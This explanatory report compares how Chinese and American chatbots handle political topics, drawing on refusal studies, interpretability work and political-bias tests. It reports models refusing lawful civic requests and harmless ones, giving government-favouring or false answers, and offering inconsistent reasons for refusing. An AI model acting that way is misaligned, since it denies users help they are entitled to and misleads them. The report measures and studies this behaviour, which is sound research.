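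He also tried to suppress the political signal inside four models, and reports that three of them then answered accurately. But their answers improved only slightly. Of 32 answers from those three models, the number that were accurate rose from 15 to 17, and the number that evaded in the party's favour fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that censored models retain the facts but don't state them.

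Within Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals disappeared while slanted answers increased. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Two models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers scored five out of five for party slant. A test that counts only refusals would rate the newer models as freer. However, another AI model gave these slant scores, and in a related check, AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as a human did.

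### Does censorship refuse by topic and safety by intensity?

Frank also claims that political censorship and safety training produce different patterns of refusal. According to him, Chinese models refuse a forbidden topic however politely the user asks, while Phi-4-mini refuses only when the wording becomes provocative. If this were true, an outsider could tell censorship from safety training by rewording a question.

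The evidence is too limited for that. He wrote 32 English prompts on eight topics, one per topic at each of four levels: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. With only eight prompts per level, a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. His 16 Chinese prompts covered only the two strongest levels.

Phi-4-mini refused none of the English prompts, even the provocative ones. It refused about three of the 16 Chinese prompts, but it was never asked a neutral question in Chinese. The figures therefore don't show that refusals rise with intensity, since they could equally reflect caution about the Chinese language. The same problem affects five of the Chinese models, which also refused nothing in English.

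Frank's own paper shows that results from eight prompts can be misleading. In a separate comparison of 46 models, he first used eight prompts per model, and Kimi K2's rate of refusing or slanting answers appeared to be 88 percentage points higher on Chinese subjects than on similar Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap shrank to nine points.

The claim about topics has somewhat better support, at least for Tiananmen. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 120 prompts in 15 political categories. The model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. The input filters that blocked a plain question about Tiananmen five times out of five fit the same pattern. But refusals on one taboo subject don't establish a general rule, and a Western service can refuse by topic too. Gemini's election restrictions in 2024 covered even neutral questions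 about candidates.

None of these prompts asked about weapons. For that subject, "intensity" would have to measure how much practical help the user wants, because a calm request for a nerve gas recipe is as dangerous as an angry one. The scale could run from the history of the gas, through its effects on the body, to instructions for making it. A fair test would need a similar scale for both subjects, with dozens of prompts at each level and in each language.

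### How models represent refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how three small models, two from Meta and one from Alibaba, process harmful requests. They averaged the internal numbers that harmful requests produced, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "direction", a pattern that researchers can add to the model's internal state to see what changes. They found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal.

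To show that the two directions have different effects, they gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the models' answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. So the models could be pushed towards refusing a request without judging it harmful, which may be what happens in over-refusal. The refusal directions were also more alike across kinds of risk than the harmfulness directions were, which suggests that a model learns many reasons to refuse but a fairly standard way of refusing.

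*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model. The signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers and the signal for refusal in the late layers, and the two were almost unrelated. The model detected harm in every language tested but refused more often in some than in others, so a lower refusal rate in one language does not necessarily mean that the model failed to detect harm there.

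Political and safety refusals seem to have a similar structure as well. Frank studied both in his follow-up, using Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model, a component in the middle layers reacted to the sensitive content and later components strengthened the push towards refusal. The components were in different places in each model, and none turned refusal on or off by itself. With the middle-layer component disabled, Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests.

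A model can handle politics and safety with a similar structure but separate mechanisms. In his first paper, Frank compared the political direction with the safety direction inside five models and found them almost unrelated in four. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, they looked nearly identical with one set of political prompts and only weakly related with a broader set.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched for internal features that one model has and another lacks. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. This doesn't show that Meta wanted the feature, since the model could have learned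 it from American websites.

### The same tools for opposed aims

A developer can use the same techniques to train a model to protect the public from nerve gas or to protect a government from criticism. The shared method is therefore poor evidence that the two restrictions are morally alike, but a developer also can't defend a restriction by calling it safety training. Judging a restriction requires looking at the rule and whom it protects.

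The wording of a model's refusals is no better guide. In the study of five chatbots, DeepSeek's model sometimes declined to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. It replied that it was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses".

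## How differently do the models behave when tested?

Chinese models refuse far more requests about Chinese politics than American models do. The difference is clearest when researchers ask for help with political action in China and then repeat the request for another country. But American models also become more cautious about China and other repressive states, and some Chinese models behave much more like American models than like other Chinese models. Four studies published in 2026 measured these differences using factual questions and requests for political criticism, social media posts, and help with civic action.

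### Factual questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The list in their supplement includes the Dalai Lama, the Tiananmen protests and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They asked most models the full set in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in random order.

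When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models all refused more often than the American ones, but their rates varied so much that ChatGLM's was much closer to the American models' than to BaiChuan's.

BaiChuan's model most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues (such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans) and protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events. The ranking was similar for the other Chinese models.

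In one of two checks on possible causes, Pan and Xu compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. The models refused less in English, but the change within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups. This suggests that censored Chinese training text doesn't fully explain why the Chinese models refuse more, since asking in English should then remove most of the gap.

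The second check used the 30 least sensitive questions, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping and the 1911 Revolution. The gap was much smaller on these questions, so weaker technology or a generally cautious design can't explain all of the overall gap. The check is less informative about the training data, because Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by searching for it on Baidu, a censored search engine. Subjects that Baidu covers well are probably also well covered in Chinese training text, so gaps in that text could produce the same pattern.

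Neither check proves that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu note that their version of ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, but they add that its academic origins might also explain its openness. The study is a better guide to the first generation of Chinese chatbots than to current ones, because seven of the nine models date from 2023. The other two, DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o, were tested in 2025.

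### The same request in another country

A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled for this by changing only the country in a request. They wrote 216 requests in which an "ordinary citizen" wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. In one, the citizen wants to organise a sit-in in Chongqing and Changsha against the Chinese government's campus-speech guidelines. A second version moves the sit-in to Boston and Denver and names the US government, and a third uses the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale.

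They sent the requests to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small models with public weights, one from each country. The table shows how many requests each group refused in English.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
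| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The tests with fictional places show that the Chinese models were not reacting only to place names. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same petition was set in Chinese cities, it refused to help and directed the user to official channels.

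The Chinese models' average refusal rate for foreign democracies is misleading because Doubao refused 61.1% of those requests, while the other three refused between 11.1% and 12.5%. Without Doubao, the average would be about 12% for foreign democracies and 82% for China, so the country a request concerned would appear to matter even more.

Two AI reviewers classified the answers, which could have introduced errors. But when people classified a sample of 480, they found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries. The study's design is much stronger than a plain comparison of Chinese and American models, because it compares each model with itself. It shows that the word "China" changes a model's response, but not whether the cause is regulation, training data or a developer's own caution.

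### Organising others and stating an opinion

Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted to do. In half of the requests, the citizen wanted to organise other people through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting, and in the rest, to write an essay or opinion piece alone. In each group, half the requests supported a government policy and half opposed it. This separates a request's collective-action potential (how far it would help people organise) from its political direction.

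They had in mind a 2013 finding by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that censors on Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could lead to collective action. If Chinese models follow the same pattern, they should tend to refuse requests about organising, even when it favours the government. The table gives the four Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over China, the foreign democracies and the fictional places.

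| Direction | Stating an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27.1 percentage points on average, and asking for help opposing the government raised them by 15.0. The models refused to help organise support for a government more often than they refused to help write an essay against one. A model trained only to protect the government from criticism would have refused the essay more often.

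Organising raised refusals less when the requests were not political. Liu and colleagues included 12 requests about ordinary community activities, and organising raised refusals of these by about eight points, compared with 27 points for political requests. With so few non-political requests and only four models, chance could explain the difference.

The effect also varies between developers. Refusal rates were higher when a request involved organising, by 49 percentage points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but DeepSeek's rate barely changed. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of all requests about China, which left little room for a difference between requests about a strike and requests for an essay.

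The Chinese models also refused 41.7% of the essays against a government, which is harder to reconcile with the theory because these requests gave nobody a way to gather a crowd. To test whether the models had misclassified the requests, Liu and colleagues asked the same models, in Chinese, to label each one instead of carrying it out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled the opinion requests as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time, so they could distinguish opinion from mobilisation even though their refusals often did not follow that distinction. Doubao refused 62 of 432 labelling tasks, and 61 of those concerned organising in China.

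Developers may have restricted too much content because they feared penalties, but Liu and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from two others: behavior carried over from ordinary safety training, and state media in the training data.

### Partial help in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the four Chinese models still became more cautious about organising, by 29 or 30 points. But the difference between China and foreign democracies shrank from about 62 points to about 18.

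Part of the reason is that the models refused less openly. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers were what Liu and colleagues call deflections, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels or hedged the help until little of it remained. The coding rules counted an answer that *only* pointed to official channels as a refusal, so most of the 23% probably included some help. For example, a citizen might ask for a petition plan and get a paragraph on orderly participation with a few general tips.

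If deflections count as failures to help, the gap between answers about China and answers about foreign democracies rises to about 32 points in Chinese, still only half the gap in English. The smaller gap doesn't mean that Chinese-speaking users get more help, because models could be refusing more about everywhere else rather than less about China. The coding of the Chinese answers was also preliminary.

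### Requests that would help an authoritarian

Liu and colleagues also compared the two countries' models on harmful requests and found no reliable difference. They took 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election, planning a coup or suppressing an opposition. They paired these with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as breaking into computers. Refusals in this test protect citizens from abuse, unlike those in the country experiment, which denied citizens lawful help.

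The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others. The refusal rate for political requests was 11.2 points lower than for the others in the Chinese group and 29.6 points lower in the American group, a difference of 18.4 points.

With only eight models, the 18.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. If origin had no effect, each division would be equally likely, and 17 of them produce a difference at least this large. That gives p = 0.243, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

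Most of the difference came from two American models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refused 20.7% of the political requests, and GPT-4o, which refused 60.3%. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 87.9%, about the same as the Chinese models. The difference disappears without Gemini and GPT-4o. Any claim that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics therefore depends heavily on which American models a researcher includes.

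### Criticism of governments around the world

The Oversight Board tested whether models protect repressive governments in general. In March 2026, its staff gave ten models seven kinds of request, including requests for a flyer, a poem, and a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader deserves support. They asked about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). They collected 13,524 responses.

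The Board's headline refusal rates, 34% for restrictive states and 14% for permissive ones, cover only the critical flyers and poems, which make up less than a third of those responses. For opinions, the average refusal rate was 41% for both groups. For texts that depicted or justified violence against the authorities, it was more than 90% for both.

The averages also combine models that behave very differently. The table shows eight of the ten, with their refusals of critical flyers and poems.

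| Model | Permissive states | Restrictive states | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, showed the widest gap. It wrote a protest flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and refused all five times to write one against Xi Jinping. In some refusals it wrote that it could not target any political leader, which its flyers against Trump contradict. Google's two models also differed sharply from each other.

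Repressive laws don't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, but requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers against its president. The models may have learned to treat anything related to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive.

Claude's wider gap does not show that it protects the Chinese government more than DeepSeek does. The restrictive group has five states, so a model that mainly refused requests about China could still have a moderate average. The Board's staff also reached all the models through American cloud services and switched off the extra filters there. They would therefore have missed any filter that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, such as the one that blocked a plain question about Tiananmen in March 2025.

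Most of the models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, whichever country the request concerned. Flyers, unlike most poems, are used to gather people, so this pattern resembles the Chinese models' caution about organising. However, the Board did not design its prompts to isolate that effect, and flyers differ from poems in other ways.

### Avoiding a topic and detecting harm

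A model may refuse to spread a claim because the claim is harmful or because the model avoids the subject altogether. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) separate these two reasons in *InfoOps Bench*. They work for Pattrn.ai, a company that monitors state-backed media. In July 2026, they asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims published by Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. They counted a model as compliant if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

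By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked safer than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kimi complied 25% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44%. To find out why, Quelle and colleagues tested the models on two more sets of 50 claims. The first set contained uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. The second contained facts critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. A model that filters out falsehoods should write both kinds of post. A model that avoids politics altogether should do poorly on both, and one that protects China should do poorly only on the second.

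| Model | State-media claims | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted two-thirds of the state-media claims but fewer than a fifth of the factual claims critical of China, a pattern that safety training against propaganda can't explain. Kimi K3 questioned or corrected 74% of the state-media claims, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so it was detecting some falsehoods. But it also refused or weakened most of the factual claims about China.

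Kimi failed to comply with about 152 of the 200 requests critical of China (50 claims in four wordings). Moonshot's own filter caused 55 of those failures, roughly a third, by blocking the request before the model could answer. The model itself refused or weakened the rest.

Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the requests to make claims critical of China than of the requests to make harmless ones. This fits a general tendency to avoid writing political posts much better than a bias toward protecting China.

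Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied almost as readily with the claims critical of China as with the uncontroversial ones. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also made ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's test, and GLM-4-9B, which gave mostly accurate answers in Frank's. Pan and Xu wondered whether ChatGLM was open because it predated the Interim Measures. But GLM 5.2 came out three years after the measures, so timing now seems less likely to be the reason than something particular to Z.ai. GLM 5.2 was also open to propaganda, promoting 76% of the state-media claims.

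The test's weaknesses include using only English prompts and relying on an AI model to judge the answers, which agreed with people about 92% of the time. The claims critical of China are also much grimmer than the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance fell by 18 points between the two sets, perhaps because it is generally careful when discussing massacres and mass detention. DeepSeek V4 Flash's drop of 78 points is too large to be explained by such caution alone. Testing the models on equally grim facts about another country would show how much of each drop is specific to China.

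### What refusal rates miss

False answers are harder to count than refusals, and they can do more damage because the user may believe them. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another response questioned whether Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, was a democracy activist.

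About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate. It would therefore look much worse than DeepSeek in a ranking by refusals but better in one by false answers.

False answers aren't always censorship, because language models also invent facts about subjects their training data covers poorly. The American models' error rates show how often this may happen. Pan and Xu's accuracy measure also differed from human judgments in 17% of cases. Ernie Bot's error rate was about 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's, which is probably not due to chance, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were too close to GPT-3.5's to tell apart.

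Omissions are even harder to count. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the national firewall. A user unfamiliar with the subject might take that for a complete answer. Pan and Xu used length as a rough sign of omission and found that the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, even excluding refusals. But DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, were about as long as GPT-4's, so length can't reliably distinguish a censored answer from a concise one.

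A model can also answer every question and still take one side, as Alibaba's newer Qwen models did in Frank's tests. DeepSeek's two models almost never refused the Oversight Board's requests for a political opinion. When they answered the question of whether there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities, the answer was always no. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, usually declined to give opinions about any government.

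The language of the test also affects the results. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese for every model they could compare, including American ones, and Liu and colleagues found more deflections in Chinese. The Oversight Board tested only in English, as did Quelle and colleagues, so their results may understate how often Chinese-speaking users get refusals or deflections.

Results from the interface for developers may differ from what users of the public chatbot see, because that interface often leaves out the filters and standing instructions that a company adds to the chatbot. Researchers prefer it because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot by hand, they found that it could respond to some questions by telling the user to change the subject and erasing the conversation. Their main results don't include such cases, or any account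 suspensions after repeated questions. Tests of Western chatbots have the same problem.

A model that refuses few obviously sensitive questions can still wrongly refuse harmless ones. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. A high refusal rate also doesn't make a model secure, since Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the ones whose restrictions were hardest to bypass.

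### Differences in kind and in degree

The clearest difference in kind is in how the models treat requests about their own government. At least three of the 18 topics in Liu and colleagues' experiment used the United States as the foreign democracy. The American models refused no requests about foreign democracies, so they helped organise sit-ins against the US government as readily as against the Belgian one. The Chinese models refused most requests of the same sort about China. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also wrote every flyer against Trump that the Board's staff requested.

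American models do treat China as a special case, however. Nearly all their refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment concerned organising in China, and the published averages imply that they refused about 45% of such requests. They refused roughly two-thirds of those against the Chinese government and a quarter of those in favour of it. American models may therefore often refuse to help a Chinese activist organise a peaceful strike. On requests about organising in China, the two countries' models differ in degree, and the American models distinguish more sharply between supporters and opponents of the government.

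The reason may still be different. In the Oversight Board's test, 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive states mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive states. That suggests concern for protesters' safety, if the stated reasons can be trusted. Either way, the activist doesn't get help, and neither does a user in Australia who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia but doesn't face the danger.

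Caution about organising also differs in degree, since requests that involved organising raised refusals by 27.1 points in the Chinese models and 14.5 in the American ones. The false answers mostly differ in degree too, because American models also get facts about Chinese politics wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reluctance to repeat established facts about China looks like a difference in kind from Gemini 3.6 Flash, but not all Chinese models share this trait, as GLM 5.2 is also Chinese and behaves almost exactly like Gemini.

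These tests are better at finding Chinese restrictions than American ones. Pan and Xu's 145 questions all concern Chinese politics, and Quelle and colleagues ran their special control only for China. An American model that answers every one of Pan and Xu's questions might still avoid subjects that cause trouble for its developer at home, such as race or gender.

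## Is Western harmlessness training itself ideological?

Western harmlessness training is ideological in the weak sense that it rests on values people dispute, and most Western chatbots also lean left on American political questions. Much of that lean probably comes from the text the models learned from before harmlessness training, and one Chinese model shows it almost as strongly as ChatGPT does. Whether this makes Western training the same kind of thing as Chinese content security depends on what "ideological" means.

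### Four charges against Western developers

American conservatives complain that chatbots favour progressive views. OpenAI found bias mainly in replies to emotionally charged prompts. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the right-leaning Media Research Center, objected that its own prompts were entirely neutral and that OpenAI's idea of political bias was too narrow. One prompt it described asked which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and required a one-word answer followed by an explanation. The wording is neutral, but a model can hardly give both sides in one word. Critics quoted by Fox News also accuse chatbots of relying on left-leaning news sources and silencing opposing views.

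Free-speech advocates object mainly to how broad the rules are. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the policies of six chatbots with international human rights standards. It found the rules on hate speech and misinformation vague and much broader than those standards would justify. It also gave the chatbots 140 requests for controversial but lawful text, and they refused about 40%. None would write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, though most wrote one in favour. A developer can't easily defend that difference as protection from harm, because both posts argue a side of the same lawful dispute. Since then, OpenAI has told its models to engage more with such subjects. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the think tank was helping to review how the company's models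 treat free expression.

Chinese officials treat this as a matter of sovereignty. China's Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) of October 2023 opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. A government-backed safety framework (人工智能安全治理框架) warned in September 2024 that AI could shape the public's values. China Daily, a state newspaper, had warned in February 2023 that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation.

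These statements continue an older dispute over "universal values" (普世价值), the idea that democracy and human rights are standards for every country. Document No. 9, a 2013 Communist Party directive, treated the promotion of universal values as an attempt to weaken the party's leadership. The equivalent charge against chatbots would be that an American model exports its country's politics when its answers treat free elections as necessary for a legitimate government. OpenAI's stated support for uses that "strengthen democratic governance" gives this charge some basis. But the Chinese documents state a position without examining how any Western model was trained.

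A fourth group worries about who chooses the values, whatever they are. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, warn that if one or a few models dominate a region or language, they may shift the ideological centre of the texts available there. OpenAI had partly accepted this concern about who chooses in February 2023, when it wrote that the public should have a say in its models' defaults and limits. Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans, but nobody outside the United States, to help write a constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it.

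A developer can't satisfy all four groups at once. A chatbot that American conservatives considered fair would still seem American to the Chinese government, and most free-speech advocates would object far more to Chinese law than to anything OpenAI does.

### How far chatbots lean left

The most recent evidence for the conservative charge is a Washington Post investigation, described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

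| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Harmlessness training in California can't fully explain the models' left-leaning answers. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese content rules, and Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as a model built on conservative principles. Even Grok gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as its competitors, or on their output. That explanation would also fit DeepSeek and Arya, although the Post's test can't confirm it.

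The percentages are best read as rough, because they are all consistent with a set of just 30 questions. If the set was that small, a single answer would change a model's score by more than three points.

The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions contradict scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would distort the facts. This is a fair defence on some subjects, but it doesn't cover GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on the wealthy, or the opposition of both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek to the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Evidence can inform these disputes, but people who agree on it can still disagree about what to do. By default, OpenAI's own rules bar its models from taking sides on such questions.

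Ordinary users notice the slant too. In about 180,000 assessments, 10,007 Americans rated nearly all the models they saw as clearly left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. When researchers instructed the models to be more neutral, users perceived less slant and were, on average, more interested in using them again.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular models a Danish newspaper's quiz for matching voters with candidates and found that they favoured centrist and left-of-centre parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

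### The dispute over questionnaires

Quizzes may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, though they are easy to score. Buyl and colleagues point out that models' answers change with the wording of a question and the order of the choices, and that few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. OpenAI likewise criticises tests such as the Political Compass, which uses multiple-choice questions to place people on a map of political views.

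Models also adjust to the person asking. Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's own bias (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*). A single slant score does not show this, because a model that leans left for an anonymous tester may lean right for a user who has just praised tax cuts.

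These problems make any exact score doubtful. But quizzes, open questions and users' ratings have different weaknesses and all show a lean to the left, so the direction of the lean is much better established than its size.

### Ideology by country of origin

Buyl and colleagues had 19 models write descriptions of 3,991 politically relevant people rather than take quizzes. The models wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages they supported. The researchers then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the people using a set of 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, to see which causes each model favoured.

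The ratings differed most along a spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Both the language of the question and the model's region of origin affected the ratings. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

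Models from the same country differed too. Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's.

In this study, which used 2024 versions, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In the Post's test of newer models, Gemini was by far the most balanced and GPT-5.5 the most left-leaning. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a developer's models don't have a fixed political leaning.

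The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences, and most developers publish too little about their training for them to do so. Each model also rated its own text, so if a model rates its favorable description of a politician as neutral, the method will miss the favorable tone. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, according to Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026).

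### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built tests of political bias that use their own models as graders. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pairing a request from the left with one from the right. For example, one might ask for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. The grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. It separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges the opposing view.

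| Model | Even-handedness, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest. It chose the topics, defined fairness, trained Claude towards that definition and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. It also tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. It was also under commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) connected the announcement with the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and the US procurement order had made evidence of neutrality useful to any company selling to the government.

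Still, Anthropic published its method and data, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. GPT-5, as an alternative grader, agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same biases.

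The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is fair is a matter of judgment, and that judgment affected Llama's score.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Answers score higher if they dismiss the user's view, amplify it, state political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, or refuse without good reason. The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged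 liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias on political topics, because most of the answers concern things like recipes, homework and computer code. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful.

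Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, yet its successor gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post. The model versions differ, and so do the tests. Anthropic mostly tests whether Claude helps both sides equally when each asks for help, while the Post tested which arguments a model offers when the user hasn't requested a side. A model can do well on the first test and still lean left on the second. Since many people ask a chatbot what it thinks, the Post's test addresses the conservatives' complaint more directly.

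### Failures in both directions

Public embarrassments have pushed developers in both political directions. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. That August, it began letting Gemini generate images of people again, starting with paying users.

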